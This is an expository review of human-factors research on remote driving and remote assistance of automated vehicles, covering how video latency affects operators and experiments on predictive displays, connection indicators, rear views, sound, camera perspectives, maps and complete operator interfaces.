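A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the picture shows a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car is therefore 17.9 metres from that spot with the shorter delay and 15.8 metres from it with the longer one. With the 300-millisecond delay, a stop line that appears 10 metres away is 5.8 metres away, and the car reaches the line when it still appears 4.2 metres away. The error equals speed multiplied by delay, so it shrinks as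 the car brakes and disappears once the car is standing still. A driver who slows down early can therefore still stop accurately.

There is no time for that in an emergency. Suppose a driver in the car, braking at 7 metres per second squared, could only just stop before hitting a child. A remote driver with the same reactions and a full-loop delay of 150 milliseconds starts braking 2.1 metres later and hits the child at about 19 kilometres per hour. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the impact speed is about 27 kilometres per hour.

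Steering a little early compensates for delay only while the delay is steady. If the delay jumps between 200 and 400 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour may be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.6 metres ahead of the picture, and a correction that was timed correctly a second ago is now too early or too late. The driver cannot tell whether the car has responded badly or has not responded yet, and may steer again before the first correction appears on the screen.

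One remedy is to hold back frames that arrive early, so that every frame appears 400 milliseconds after the camera took it. This makes the picture older on average but the delay predictable. Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, use the same reasoning to justify testing a fixed delay, since a system can treat the largest delay in a known range as its working value. Frames that take longer than 400 milliseconds to arrive still miss their display time, and a longer buffer to catch them would delay all the others.

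### What drivers do when the picture is late

The Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI) has run four experiments on how delay affects remote drivers and whether they notice it. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compares participants' comments and ratings across all four.

| Experiment | Participants | Latencies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 31 | 89, 189 and 289 ms |
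| Simulator, with a low and a high camera | 31 | 89 and 239 ms |
| Improved simulator | 52 | 74, 189 and 289 ms |
| Real vehicle on a test track | 18 | 155, 295 and 495 ms |

In the simulators, participants drove through a town and along a faster country road, each with five hazards, such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers hid the latency from everyone except 26 people in the experiment with the improved simulator. On the test track, which was 36 kilometres away, operators followed a line, drove a slalom, reversed to a loading dock and parked.

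Hardly anyone in the simulators noticed the delay. Only three of the participants who weren't told about it mentioned a difference in delay between laps, and two of them raced cars online. Others blamed stiff brakes, oversensitive steering or their own tiredness. In two of the simulator experiments, participants rated their control of the vehicle significantly lower with a delay of 289 milliseconds, but their driving hardly differed. On the test track, most people noticed that something had changed at 495 milliseconds, although some blamed the harder steering on wind. Preliminary results show that they also found driving with that delay more demanding.

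Drivers who mistake the effects of delay for tiredness may take a break when they should slow down, and drivers who blame the brakes may press harder. A latency figure on the display could correct these mistakes. The participants drove the same route repeatedly and learned where the hazards were, and one braked wherever a car might appear. The experiments therefore probably understate the effect of the same delay on an unfamiliar street.

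Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay together with poor video. Their 25 participants drove past construction sites, pedestrians and a faulty level crossing. Four drives combined an extra delay of 100 or 300 milliseconds, on top of the 413 already in the system, with a video stream of 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. A fifth drive had no added delay and a much better picture. With 300 added milliseconds, participants reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often. With the 2,000-kilobit stream, they drove within 2 kilometres per hour of their speed in the fifth drive. The researchers could not show this for the 500-kilobit stream.

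Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.5, so the longer delay could slightly reduce crashes or greatly increase them. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put more weight on heart rate and suggest using it to detect overload, but their results table does not support this well. It implies that, at the shorter delay, heart rate was 14 beats per minute higher with the better picture. It also shows both heart rate and the time between beats rising with latency, although one should fall as the other rises.

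Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, tested an unstable link. Six trained staff members drove 51 passengers in a simulator, once with a total loop delay below 50 milliseconds and once with an average delay of 300 milliseconds, varying by 100 milliseconds either way, and 2 percent data loss. When another car cut in, the share of large steering inputs was 55 percent on the good link and 76 percent on the bad one. After the cut-in, the operators' gaze narrowed on the bad link but widened again on the good one. The longer delay, the variation and the data loss always occurred together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the variation. The researchers also picked these results from 1,422 measures partly because they differed between the two conditions, which makes them look stronger than they would in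 a fresh sample.

### Why the quoted limits disagree

Jernberg and Andersson list latency limits that researchers often cite. Latency above 170 milliseconds harms performance. Up to 250 is tolerable, 300 is manageable for a trained operator, 500 is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed, and continuous driving is impossible with latency above 700. These figures are hard to compare because some refer to one direction and others to the full loop, and some include only the delay that an experimenter added. In the experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, latency was well above the 300-millisecond limit even in the best condition.

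The distance a car travels during a delay also depends on its speed. A car covers 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds at 50 kilometres per hour, and the same distance in 500 milliseconds at 15 kilometres per hour. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* therefore describes its system as safe below 20 kilometres per hour, despite occasional long delays.

The effect of delay also depends on the driving task. A 2019 experiment by Neumeier and others, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds on courses that included cones, parking and a double curve. Driving was not significantly worse at 150 milliseconds. At 300, it was clearly worse among the cones but often acceptable in simple or slow tasks. A driver on an empty straight road makes few corrections and has time to see the result of each, while a driver steering between cones must make several in quick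 succession, each depending on the one before.

The effect of delay that an experiment finds depends on what the researchers measure. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), ten people steered a small robot with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. They slowed down considerably as the delay grew but still steered less accurately, especially beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. Recording only collisions could have missed the effect of the delay, because the drivers slowed down. When drivers have to keep their speed up, measuring only time could miss the effect instead. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) set such a requirement by excluding runs with an average speed below 18 kilometres per hour. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under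 Network Latency* (2026) replaces the driver with an automatic lane-keeping controller, which makes the runs comparable but cannot show how a person would adapt.

*Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) reports that people in virtual environments can detect delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds. Most drivers in VTI's simulator, however, did not notice a delay of 289 milliseconds, so a driver's impression that the connection is fine is poor evidence of its quality.

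These limits all concern remote driving, but a delayed picture can also mislead a remote assistant whose vehicle is stationary. If the assistant tells the vehicle to turn left across traffic, an oncoming car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is 4.2 metres closer than it appears in a picture 300 milliseconds old, and it gets closer still while the command travels to the vehicle.

### Four responses to a poor link

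Designers can respond to a poor link in four ways, which ask quite different things of the operator.

| Response | Example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Show a number or icon | "280 ms" or two signal bars | Judge how far to trust the picture, and slow down |
| Warn at a threshold | "Picture too old for this speed" | Slow down at once, or stop before a difficult junction |
| Draw the consequence | The car's estimated position, and the road it needs to stop | Steer and brake by the corrected position, and keep that stretch of road clear |
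| Act without the operator | The vehicle limits its speed or stops | Watch what it does, inform passengers, and decide when to continue |

Operators can use the displayed delay more easily before a manoeuvre than during one, when they have no time to convert it into a distance. A remote assistant who sees that the picture is two seconds old can wait for a new one before confirming that the lane is clear.

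With a warning, the operator does not have to watch the number, but someone has to choose the threshold. It should depend on speed, because the same delay matters more when the car is going faster. If the limit were two metres travelled unseen, the warning would come on at a delay of 144 milliseconds at 50 kilometres per hour and 480 milliseconds at 15 kilometres per hour. The warning should also switch off at a lower value than it switches on, so that it does not flicker when the link hovers around the limit. Han and colleagues propose a cue when the link and control have recovered, so that operators start looking around again, but have not yet tested it.

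When the link fails completely, only the vehicle can act, because the operator's commands no longer reach it. A vehicle can also correct commands that arrive late. In a simulation with a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds, the controller in *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) steered between closely placed obstacles without a collision. This works only if the vehicle's own sensors recognise the obstacles, and the vehicle may have requested help because they did not.

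Operators still need a display when the car acts automatically. If the car slows down because the link is weak, an operator who does not know the reason may press the accelerator harder. After an automatic stop, the operator also needs to know whether the car is ready to accept commands again.

### Graf's predictive corridor

The predictive corridor, which Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues first presented in 2020, is the most detailed attempt to show the effect of a delay visually. It is a strip as wide as the vehicle, drawn on the road in the delayed video. A blue part runs from the vehicle's position in the picture to its estimated current position, and a green part continues from there to where the vehicle would stop. The green part comes from an earlier display, the Free Corridor, which shows the path a vehicle will follow while braking if it loses its connection. An operator who keeps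 the strip clear of cones and people therefore also keeps the emergency braking path clear.

To draw the blue part, the workstation has to predict how the vehicle is turning. Earlier methods used the speed and rate of turn that the vehicle reported, but these reports arrive late. When the operator turns the wheel, the predicted path therefore stays straight until the command has reached the vehicle and its response has come back. Graf added the operator's own steering input, which the workstation knows immediately. The software draws the path as a clothoid, a curve whose bend increases or decreases steadily along its length. In a simulated double lane change at 15 kilometres per hour, with 200 milliseconds of delay in each direction, this method reduced the average error in the predicted position by 7.3 percent compared with the earlier one.

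The green part follows a circular arc. Its length is the distance the car covers during the video delay, the operator's reaction, the command's transmission and the activation of the brakes, plus the braking distance. Graf assumed 400 milliseconds for the two transmission delays and 1.15 seconds for reaction and brake activation. At 15 kilometres per hour, the car covers 1.7 metres during the transmission delays and 4.8 metres during reaction and brake activation.

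Graf gives the formula *v*²/*a* for the braking distance, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. The usual formula is *v*²/2*a*, so the printed version doubles the distance. At 15 kilometres per hour and an assumed deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this adds only 1.1 metres, and the error is on the safe side. At 50 kilometres per hour it would add 12 metres, and drivers might brake for people whom the car would never reach. The operator's reaction time also lengthens the strip, although a car that brakes by itself after losing its connection does not wait for the operator. The green part therefore ends closer to where the operator could stop the car than to where the car would stop by itself.

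Graf tested the corridor in a simulator with 32 people, three quarters of whom had steered a drone, a model car or something similar. The total loop delay was a constant 400 milliseconds, and the speed limit was 15 kilometres per hour. Participants changed lanes twice between cones in one task and made an emergency stop before a line on a straight road in the other. Everyone did each task five times with the corridor and five times without it.

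| Measure | Without corridor | With corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Cones hit per run | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Average distance from the stop line | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Higher | 22.5 percent lower |

The driving results are modest. Graf reports that participants hit significantly fewer cones with the corridor, but the difference (*t* = -1.87 with 31 degrees of freedom) is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test. The two-sided p-value is about 0.07. Participants still hit almost six cones per run with the corridor, so it did not make the course easy.

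Graf counts the greater distance from the stop line as an advantage, because drivers without the corridor stopped closer to the line with each attempt. But those drivers still stopped 3.9 metres short of the line on average, and none of them crossed it. Drivers with the corridor stopped another 70 centimetres back. The corridor may have made them more careful, or they may have taken its end as the place where the car would stop and left a margin.

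The evidence on workload is stronger, but it comes from facial temperature rather than the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Graf's test of the questionnaire scores has five degrees of freedom, which suggests that it compared the averages of the six scales and not the scores of 32 people. Graf also used a thermal camera to measure the temperature difference between the forehead and the nose, which tends to grow with mental effort. Without the corridor, this difference was 0.31 degrees greater in the lane change and 0.24 degrees greater in the emergency stop, both highly significant results. Participants did not look significantly more at the area of the corridor when it was visible. This is some evidence that the corridor did not capture their attention, but there were no pedestrians for them to overlook.

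The connection never failed during the experiment, so participants never needed the green part for its original purpose. Graf also compared the complete corridor only with plain video. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the benefit came from the corrected position, the stopping distance, or simply a strip showing the car's width.

### Other predictive displays

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) describes an experiment with a much shorter delay. Twenty-nine students drove through a simulated town with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and cars to overtake. They drove with a 50-millisecond delay, with a 150-millisecond delay, and with a 150-millisecond delay plus a display that showed the car's predicted position as a black extension of the car. The display did not improve their driving or reduce their workload, but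 there was little for it to correct, because the longer delay had not significantly worsened either.

Older experiments summarised in the same article found larger benefits with longer delays. In a simulation by Brudnak, a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced speed by 30 percent and increased deviation from the path by 148 percent. A predictive display raised speed by 29 percent and cut deviation by 35 percent compared with the delay alone. With the display, drivers were still about 10 percent slower than without any delay and strayed about 60 percent further from the path. Dybvik and others found a 20 percent improvement in a precision task at 700 milliseconds, but no significant reduction in overall workload. People who described themselves as gamers benefited almost twice as much.

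One older result does not fit this pattern. Prakash and others found that a predictive display significantly reduced path deviation in corners and lane changes at 10 kilometres per hour, even though the delay was only 70 to 150 milliseconds and the car moved no more than 42 centimetres in that time. The display may have helped because the delay varied. Drivers may also have benefited from seeing the car's course drawn on the road, which would help them follow a line even without delay. None of these experiments tested the display on a fast link, so their results do not separate the two benefits.

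If the display corrects only the car's own position, it still shows everything else where it was when the camera recorded it. That works for the cones, but not for the man in the yellow jacket, who is moving. Sharma and Rajamani, in *Teleoperation Enhancement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Estimation Based Predictive Display*, propose also estimating the paths of other vehicles and updating the picture of the surroundings between camera frames. This would help a remote assistant judge a gap in traffic, because the assistant's own vehicle is standing still while the traffic moves. But if a pedestrian stopped suddenly, the prediction would show them still walking until new data arrived.

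A more ambitious idea is to generate the current camera image. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five general-purpose video models on simulated driving. Each model received up to nine frames and generated the next eight, which cover about half a second. No model was at once accurate, stable over the eight frames and fast enough for live video. The researchers did not adapt the models to driving, so a specialised one might do better.

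Accuracy is probably a more serious obstacle than speed. One of the models drifted towards a generic street scene at low resolution. Operators can see that a strip drawn on the video is an estimate, but a realistic generated picture looks like camera footage and might show an empty lane where a worker is standing. Khalil and Kwon did not test the pictures on operators.

### Does a connection indicator help by itself?

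No published experiment appears to have compared how operators of road vehicles perform with and without a latency figure or signal indicator, while keeping everything else the same. The experts who rated latency and network quality as highly as marked obstacles may be right, but their opinion has not been tested in this way. Three related experiments suggest what the results might be.

Cardinaels and colleagues came close to testing timing information alone. Their 24 participants steered a simulated robot with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the shortest possible between the Earth and the Moon. None had experience with such robots. One display showed when each command would take effect, another showed the path the robot would take, and a third added how far rough ground might push it off that path. Showing the path made participants faster, lowered their workload and made them less prone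 to give a command and wait to see the result. Adding the possible deviation lowered workload but did not significantly improve performance. The display of command timing had no measurable effect.

This result is weak evidence against showing timing alone. The delay never changed, so participants could learn it within a few commands and then had little use for the display. Remote drivers on a mobile network face much shorter but less predictable delays.

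VTI compared 26 drivers who knew their latency with 26 who did not, in conditions closer to road traffic. Both groups drove about equally well. The informed drivers described deliberate strategies, such as driving more defensively, while the others adapted without knowing why. Knowing the latency seems to have changed how people explained their driving more than how they drove. But the researchers told the informed drivers a fixed value for each lap, so the experiment did not test a readout that changes with the connection.

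Jernberg and Andersson nevertheless argue for transparent latency information, because people on the test track who noticed the changes without being told about them were more negative and sometimes almost hostile. They were also driving a real vehicle with up to 495 milliseconds of latency, compared with 289 in the simulators. The longer delay could explain their frustration just as well as the lack of information.

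Only one of the three experiments tested a network indicator, and it used a search robot. In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) had people steer the robot through a maze for up to three minutes to find symbols on the walls. The run ended if the robot lost its connection. Ten people saw an ordinary signal bar with a percentage. Another ten saw the same bar and a coloured border around the video, green on the side where the signal was stronger and red where it was weaker.

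People with the border found 4.5 symbols on average, compared with 2.6 for the others, and kept the robot running for 168 seconds instead of 121. They did not report significantly more mental effort. Four of them lost the connection, compared with six in the other group, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had the signal bar, so the experiment does not show whether the bar helped. It does suggest that knowing how strong the signal is helps less than knowing where it will improve.

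The coloured border would not work on a road because a car cannot leave its lane to find a better signal. The nearest equivalent is a map that marks areas of weak signal, which would let an operator choose another street or wait until the junction ahead is clear before entering such an area.

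## Experiments on maps, mirrors, sound and camera views

A map of weak signal areas, a rear view or an extra camera view would draw some of the operator's attention away from the rest of the screen. Whether they are worth adding depends partly on what people already take in from an ordinary forward view.

### What viewers notice in plain video

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten British drivers to watch eight videos. The researchers had cut the videos from a 32-minute drive on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets, and removed the sound. When each video stopped, participants imagined themselves as the driver and said aloud what was happening and what would happen next.

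Participants could name anything, but they first heard a model answer that mentioned houses, trees, passing cars, a signpost and a cyclist, which may have influenced what they talked about.

The answers came to more than 8,000 words. The researchers split them into single items, such as "country lane", and grouped similar items into categories. They derived the categories from the answers rather than from Endsley's three levels of awareness. Two coders often disagreed at first about where an item belonged. After they discussed these cases and refined the rules, they reached at least 80 percent agreement in every category.

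| Question | Category | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Road and its surroundings | 30% |
| | Manoeuvres of the viewer's car and others | 23% |
| | The viewer's own position, speed and decisions | 21% |
| | Other vehicles | 21% |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% |
| | Anticipated hazards | 1% |
| What will happen next? | The viewer's own actions | 43% |
| | Actions of other road users | 25% |
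| | Hazards | 19% |
| | Changes in the road | 13% |

About 9 percent of what people said about the present concerned the position of other cars relative to the viewer's car, and about 8 percent concerned the layout of the road (bends, junctions, lanes). Signs and traffic lights accounted for 3 to 4 percent, and the viewer's speed for less than 2 percent.

These shares show what people mention, which is not the same as what an operator needs. The videos had no speedometer, so participants had little to say about speed. Pedestrians had a low share because few appeared, but every participant mentioned them when they were present. The route had no roadworks, so the study can't show how people would describe cones or a worker's hand signals.

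Participants differed widely in how much they said, with one saying 90 percent less than another. They also differed in what they described. Some repeatedly named the speed limit, while others kept describing trees and houses. Part of this is how people talk, but a few never mentioned an abandoned refuse truck on the verge, even though its driver might have been on foot further along the road. Participants also reported things that were not in the videos, including a second roundabout and a car flashing its lights. One said they had indicated before passing a parked vehicle, which the video could not have shown. They seem to have filled gaps with what normally happens on a road, which is risky for a remote operator because the vehicle requests help when something abnormal is happening.

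### Turning the descriptions into a test

Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, used the categories to write an awareness test. It has 16 driving videos, each followed by three questions, one each on perception, comprehension and prediction. Good questions were hard to write. A pilot with 12 people showed, for example, that anyone could explain why the sun might be a hazard without watching the video. Mutzenich changed more than half of the 48 questions as a result.

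Mutzenich then analysed the answers of 94 people to see which questions the same people tended to get right. The questions grouped by subject more than by Endsley's levels. The four groups concerned the surroundings, hazards, driving manoeuvres and other road users. If this is right, separate scores for perception and comprehension may mean little in driving.

The grouping is tentative because it accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in the answers, 94 people is a small sample for 48 questions, and one statistical check suggested eight groups instead of four. The group for other road users has only three questions, two of them about the same parked council vehicle, so it may mostly measure whether participants noticed that vehicle. Still, the analysis suggests testing a display element with questions about its own subject. For instance, a general awareness score could easily miss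 the benefit of a rear view if none of the questions are about the traffic behind.

### A rear view that lowered awareness

This problem affects Mutzenich's own experiment on rear views and sound, which supplied the 94 people's answers. Each person watched four videos with a rear view and sound, four with only the rear view, four with only sound, and four with neither. The rear view was a moving inset in the top left corner of the forward video, about 30 percent of its size. Participants typed their answers and rated their confidence in each one.

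Participants answered about half of the questions correctly. Scores were significantly lower with the rear view than without it, although the rear view explained only about 1 percent of the variation in scores. The result was the same when Mutzenich counted only confident correct answers. This reduced the scores by more than a quarter, so many of the correct answers were partly guesses.

Mutzenich expected the rear view to help but suggests that it distracted people. Someone looking at the inset when a sign goes by will probably not be able to say what was on the sign. Participants do not seem to have noticed the distraction, since they rated the mental demand of the task at about 65 out of 100 with or without the rear view. Operators may therefore not report that a screen is too busy, even when asked.

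Divided attention is a plausible explanation, but the inset also hid part of the forward view. Mutzenich had checked that no question depended on the hidden part, but it could still have contained helpful context. Showing a black rectangle in the same place would have separated the two effects, and Mutzenich recommends this for future studies.

A more serious limitation is that every question had to be answerable without the rear view, so the experiment could detect the inset's drawbacks but hardly any of its benefits. For example, an operator who sends the car around the cones at the roadworks needs to know whether a cyclist is coming up beside it, and no question tested anything like this. The result shows that a rear view can take some attention away from the road ahead, but not that operators are better off without one.

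Other evidence suggests when a rear view is useful. One of the ten participants in the 2021 study remembered looking at the rear view only once, while waiting behind a parked car, to see how many vehicles were queuing behind. In eye-tracking research that Mutzenich cites, people watching driving videos after a takeover request divided their attention equally between the road and the mirrors for the first two to four seconds, then looked at the rear-view mirror less and less. In early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, operators began by looking around with the cameras, even though the automatic panning took 18 seconds.

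A rear view may therefore help most at takeover and before the vehicle moves sideways, and mainly distract at other times. A display could enlarge it at those moments, but Nick and colleagues warn that changing the layout also requires mental effort from the operator. Keeping the rear view in one place and dimming it when it is not needed might reduce that effort.

Wolf and colleagues' expert ratings could not show whether adding one element distracts operators from the others, because the experts rated each element separately. The amount of distraction probably depends on the element. Operators tend to look repeatedly at a moving picture but can read a latency figure in one glance, so Mutzenich's result applies less to adding a number than to adding a second video.

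### Sound

Sound made no significant difference to the scores, but again no question depended on it. In the one video with a car horn, people did better with sound than without. Mutzenich treats this as anecdotal because it comes from a single video.

Sound may be more useful as a directional warning than as background noise. In a driving simulation by Ho and Spence, cited by Mutzenich, people reacted faster to a car approaching from behind when the horn also came from behind than when it came from another direction. Directional sound could alert an operator to check the rear view, so they would not have to keep looking at it. This would require several microphones on the vehicle and speakers or headphones that reproduce the direction.

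Mutzenich also asked participants how fast the car was going in each video. The answers could have shown a benefit of sound, because engine and tyre noise are clues to speed, but technical problems made them unusable. Sound also did not make people feel more present in the scene, as it had in many earlier studies. All the presence ratings were low, around 20 out of 100. Mutzenich suspects that some people misread the scale, which ran in the opposite direction to the one before it.

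The result is consistent with working remote drivers' reports that sound was useful. Those drivers were controlling a car and could use its sound to judge how it responded, whereas Mutzenich's participants watched recordings at home and listened through their own speakers.

### Views from above and all around

A bird's-eye view shows the vehicle and its surroundings from directly above. Because it does not distort distances as a forward camera does, it should help drivers judge whether a car fits between cones and a kerb. Boker and Lanir (2023), in *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving*, compared a forward view alone with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. Adding the bird's-eye view did not improve drivers' awareness, and in some cases made important features of the surroundings harder to perceive. Boker and Lanir published a second paper on the question,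 *Don't Let the Pigeon Drive the Bus!*, in 2026.

In the remote assistance experiment in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people used one camera view at a time to help a shuttle turn left, with and without fog and highlighting boxes. The cameras were virtual, so the researchers could put them anywhere.

| View | Camera | Oncoming traffic comes into view | Pedestrians come into view |
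|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's view | 3.2 m high | 116 m ahead | 7.7 m ahead |
| From behind and above | 7 m high, 12 m behind the front of the shuttle | 116 m ahead | 2 m behind |
| Bird's-eye view | 30 m high, pointing straight down | 69.5 m ahead | 15.8 m behind |

The paper's table appears to swap the headings of the two raised views, so the values here are matched to the views by camera angle. The bird's-eye view shows a pedestrian who is still approaching from behind the shuttle, but it shows oncoming cars much later.

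Averaged over all conditions, the choice of view had no significant effect on self-rated awareness, mental demand, usability or collisions. People decided slightly faster with the bird's-eye view than with the view from behind. In fog, one of the raised views did worse without boxes, but this disadvantage largely disappeared with boxes. The paper is inconsistent about which view did worse. It is the view from behind in the discussion of the results, but the design advice is to be careful with the bird's-eye view. The bird's-eye view seems more plausible, because its camera was 30 metres up and the fog limited visibility to 25 metres.

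Boker and Lanir found that adding a second picture could get in the way, but Schrank and colleagues found little overall difference when they replaced the picture instead. Together with Mutzenich's result, this suggests that having to watch two pictures may be more of a problem than the unfamiliar angle of one of them. The comparison is loose because one study concerned driving and the other a stationary vehicle, and because Schrank and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their awareness.

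Real vehicles also have no camera 30 metres above them, so the system has to use roadside cameras or construct the view from the vehicle's own cameras and sensors. Schrank and colleagues note that a constructed view can be inaccurate and lacks height information. A branch hanging over the lane could then look the same as one lying on it, and the operator would have to check the forward camera anyway.

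A headset also lets operators see more without placing pictures side by side. Mutzenich compared 360-degree driving videos in a headset and on a screen by asking people to choose a response on a keypad. They decided faster and more accurately with the headset, perhaps because they could look to the side by turning their heads. The experiment tested quick decisions, so the result may not carry over to a whole working day. Nick and colleagues point out that wearing a headset for a shift of several hours could add to the operator's load.

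### Why remote assistants saw little use for a map

The studies disagree most about maps. In Karlsruhe, Nick and colleagues' participants rated the relevance of their dashboard's map at 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, far below the front view and the side mirrors. Wolf and colleagues' assistance experts had rated a map 1.75 out of 2 during operation. With both scales converted to 0–100, the map scores 12 in Karlsruhe and 88 among the experts. The mean and spread of the Karlsruhe ratings imply that at least 12 participants gave the map the lowest score and at least one gave it a 5 or more.

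The static display in the Karlsruhe study may explain why the whole dashboard scored low, but not why the map came near the bottom. The map was a satellite image that did not follow the vehicle, so it could not show where the vehicle was. But a speed readout that never changes is just as useless, and speed and sensor information on the same dashboard still scored higher than the map.

The task explains the order better. Each request concerned a single recorded scene, such as a narrow street or roadworks, and took an average of 28 to 36 seconds to resolve, depending on the input method. The next request followed three to eight seconds later. No vehicle had a destination or a closed street to avoid. Participants also solved the same six situations three times, which gave them even less reason to find out where the vehicle was.

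The map may also have duplicated information on another screen. The workstation had three screens, with the video at the top, the dashboard in the middle and a touchscreen at the bottom. The touchscreen showed a simplified drawing of the road from above, with the obstacle as a blue rectangle and a small section of map beside it. Participants drew their paths on this drawing, which already showed how the road ran around the obstacle.

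Finally, the two groups may have understood the job differently. The experts, who had a whole fleet in mind, were probably thinking about getting each vehicle to its destination. In Karlsruhe, the job ended when the participant had dealt with the obstacle. The broader view has some legal support, since Schrank and colleagues list selecting or changing the itinerary among the things a remote assistant may do under EU rules.

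Eye tracking could show whether participants ignored the dashboard or looked at it and found nothing useful. Nick and colleagues recorded gaze, but their paper gives no results for each screen. Even those results would not isolate the map, because the dashboard also showed speed and sensor information.

These explanations can be tested against each other. If duplication is the main reason, removing the drawing from the touchscreen should raise the map's rating even when there is only one obstacle to pass. If the task is the main reason, the rating should rise when the street is completely closed, with or without the drawing. The experts' view of the job would be a more likely explanation if they still rated the map highly after solving the Karlsruhe scenarios themselves.

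### Three uses of a map

"Map" can also mean quite different displays. When a car is at the roadworks, its remote operator might use a map to locate it, choose another route, or see the road layout around it.

| Use | What the map has to show | When the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the vehicle | Street names, the vehicle's position and direction | At takeover, or when calling police or site staff |
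| Choosing a detour | Several streets, closures, one-way rules, the area where the vehicle may drive | After deciding that the car cannot get past |
| Seeing the road layout | Lanes, kerbs, junctions and obstacles within some tens of metres | While planning a path or judging what is around a bend |

A line of text giving the street and nearest junction may be enough to locate the vehicle, and it takes up much less of the screen than a map. A satellite image can confirm that the car is beside a landmark a site manager has mentioned, such as a petrol station, provided the image follows the car. None of the experiments here tested whether operators locate a vehicle faster with a map than with text.

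A proper map is most clearly useful for choosing a detour, because the forward camera doesn't show the streets the car might use instead. The experiments covered this use least. Neither the Karlsruhe scenarios nor the 50-metre drive in Wolf and colleagues' prototype required a detour. The low ratings from these studies are therefore weak evidence against giving operators a route map.

The evidence on road layout is mixed. Viewers in the 2021 study often mentioned bends and junctions without being asked, which suggests that layout is part of how people make sense of a road, but they described it from the video alone. A map adds most where the camera cannot see, such as beyond the next bend or behind a parked lorry. However, a stored map can be wrong where the operator most needs it. At roadworks, for example, it still shows the lane that the cones have closed. A live view built from the vehicle's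 sensors would avoid this only if the sensors recognised the cones.

The three uses need different scales, so a single fixed map will serve at least one of them badly. A map wide enough to plan a detour shows the roadworks only as a dot. Remote assistants could zoom in and out while the vehicle stands still, which would take a few seconds. Remote drivers would have to take their eyes off the road to zoom, and Boker and Lanir's results give little reason to think that a permanent close-up from above would help them. It would be safer to choose the detour before setting off and show only the next turn while the vehicle is moving.

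## Tests of complete operator interfaces

Remote operators use a map, a rear view or a highlighting box alongside other display elements, so researchers also test complete interfaces to find out whether people can work with the combination. In the roadworks case, such a test could show whether operators notice the request, work out what has closed the lane and send a usable instruction within a minute.

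A test of a complete interface cannot show which element helped. If 30 people use a workplace with a map, marked obstacles and a latency figure, and all of them get the car past the cones, the marked obstacles may have helped while the map slowed everyone down. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the map, change nothing else and repeat the test. The assistance screen that Wolf and colleagues built from their experts' ratings has 29 elements, so testing each of them this way would take 29 comparisons, and more if some elements only help together. Most researchers have instead compared two versions that differ in many elements, or tested a single version.

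The way operators pass instructions to the vehicle also affects a complete interface's usability score and the number of requests they resolve. The 23 participants in *Introducing ROADS* guided vehicles using three methods, with up to four requests waiting at once. They preferred path planning, which also scored highest for usability, and resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance.

### Full and reduced displays

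In *Effective remote automated vehicle operation*, Gafert, Mirnig and colleagues (2023) varied how much information remote drivers saw. They turned 36 of Graf and Hussmann's requirements into 19 display elements. Sixteen people with no experience of remote operation then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a real miniature vehicle, while a headset showed them either the full set or a reduced one. From the results, the researchers derived separate sets of basic elements for orientation, when the operator works out the situation, and for navigation, when the operator drives.

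This supports the idea that an operator's needs change during an intervention, with evidence from people who drove a miniature vehicle rather than from experts imagining the task. But nobody gets hurt if a miniature vehicle hits a kerb, so the participants may have been content with less information than they would want for a car. The two versions also differed in several elements at once.

In a similar comparison for remote assistance, Wolf and colleagues had their 36 laypeople use the click-through prototype once with a fixed screen and once with an adaptive one. Both versions used a single screen, which showed the vehicle's data on its bonnet at the bottom of the picture and most other elements along the top edge, where they hid little of the road. The tint of both versions changed from green to blue when the operator had to act.

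The fixed screen showed all 29 elements throughout. The adaptive screen hid nine of them until the operator began to guide the vehicle. The nine included latency, steering angle, and the marked obstacles and signs.

| Measure | Fixed screen (always first) | Adaptive screen (always second) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SUS score | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Mean time | 76.7 s | 64.8 s |
| Median time | 61.7 s | 41.3 s |
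| Clicks outside the road, all participants | 10 | 14 |

The differences in usability and time are too large to attribute to chance. The median time fell by a third, but the mean fell only half as much because a few people took a very long time with the adaptive screen.

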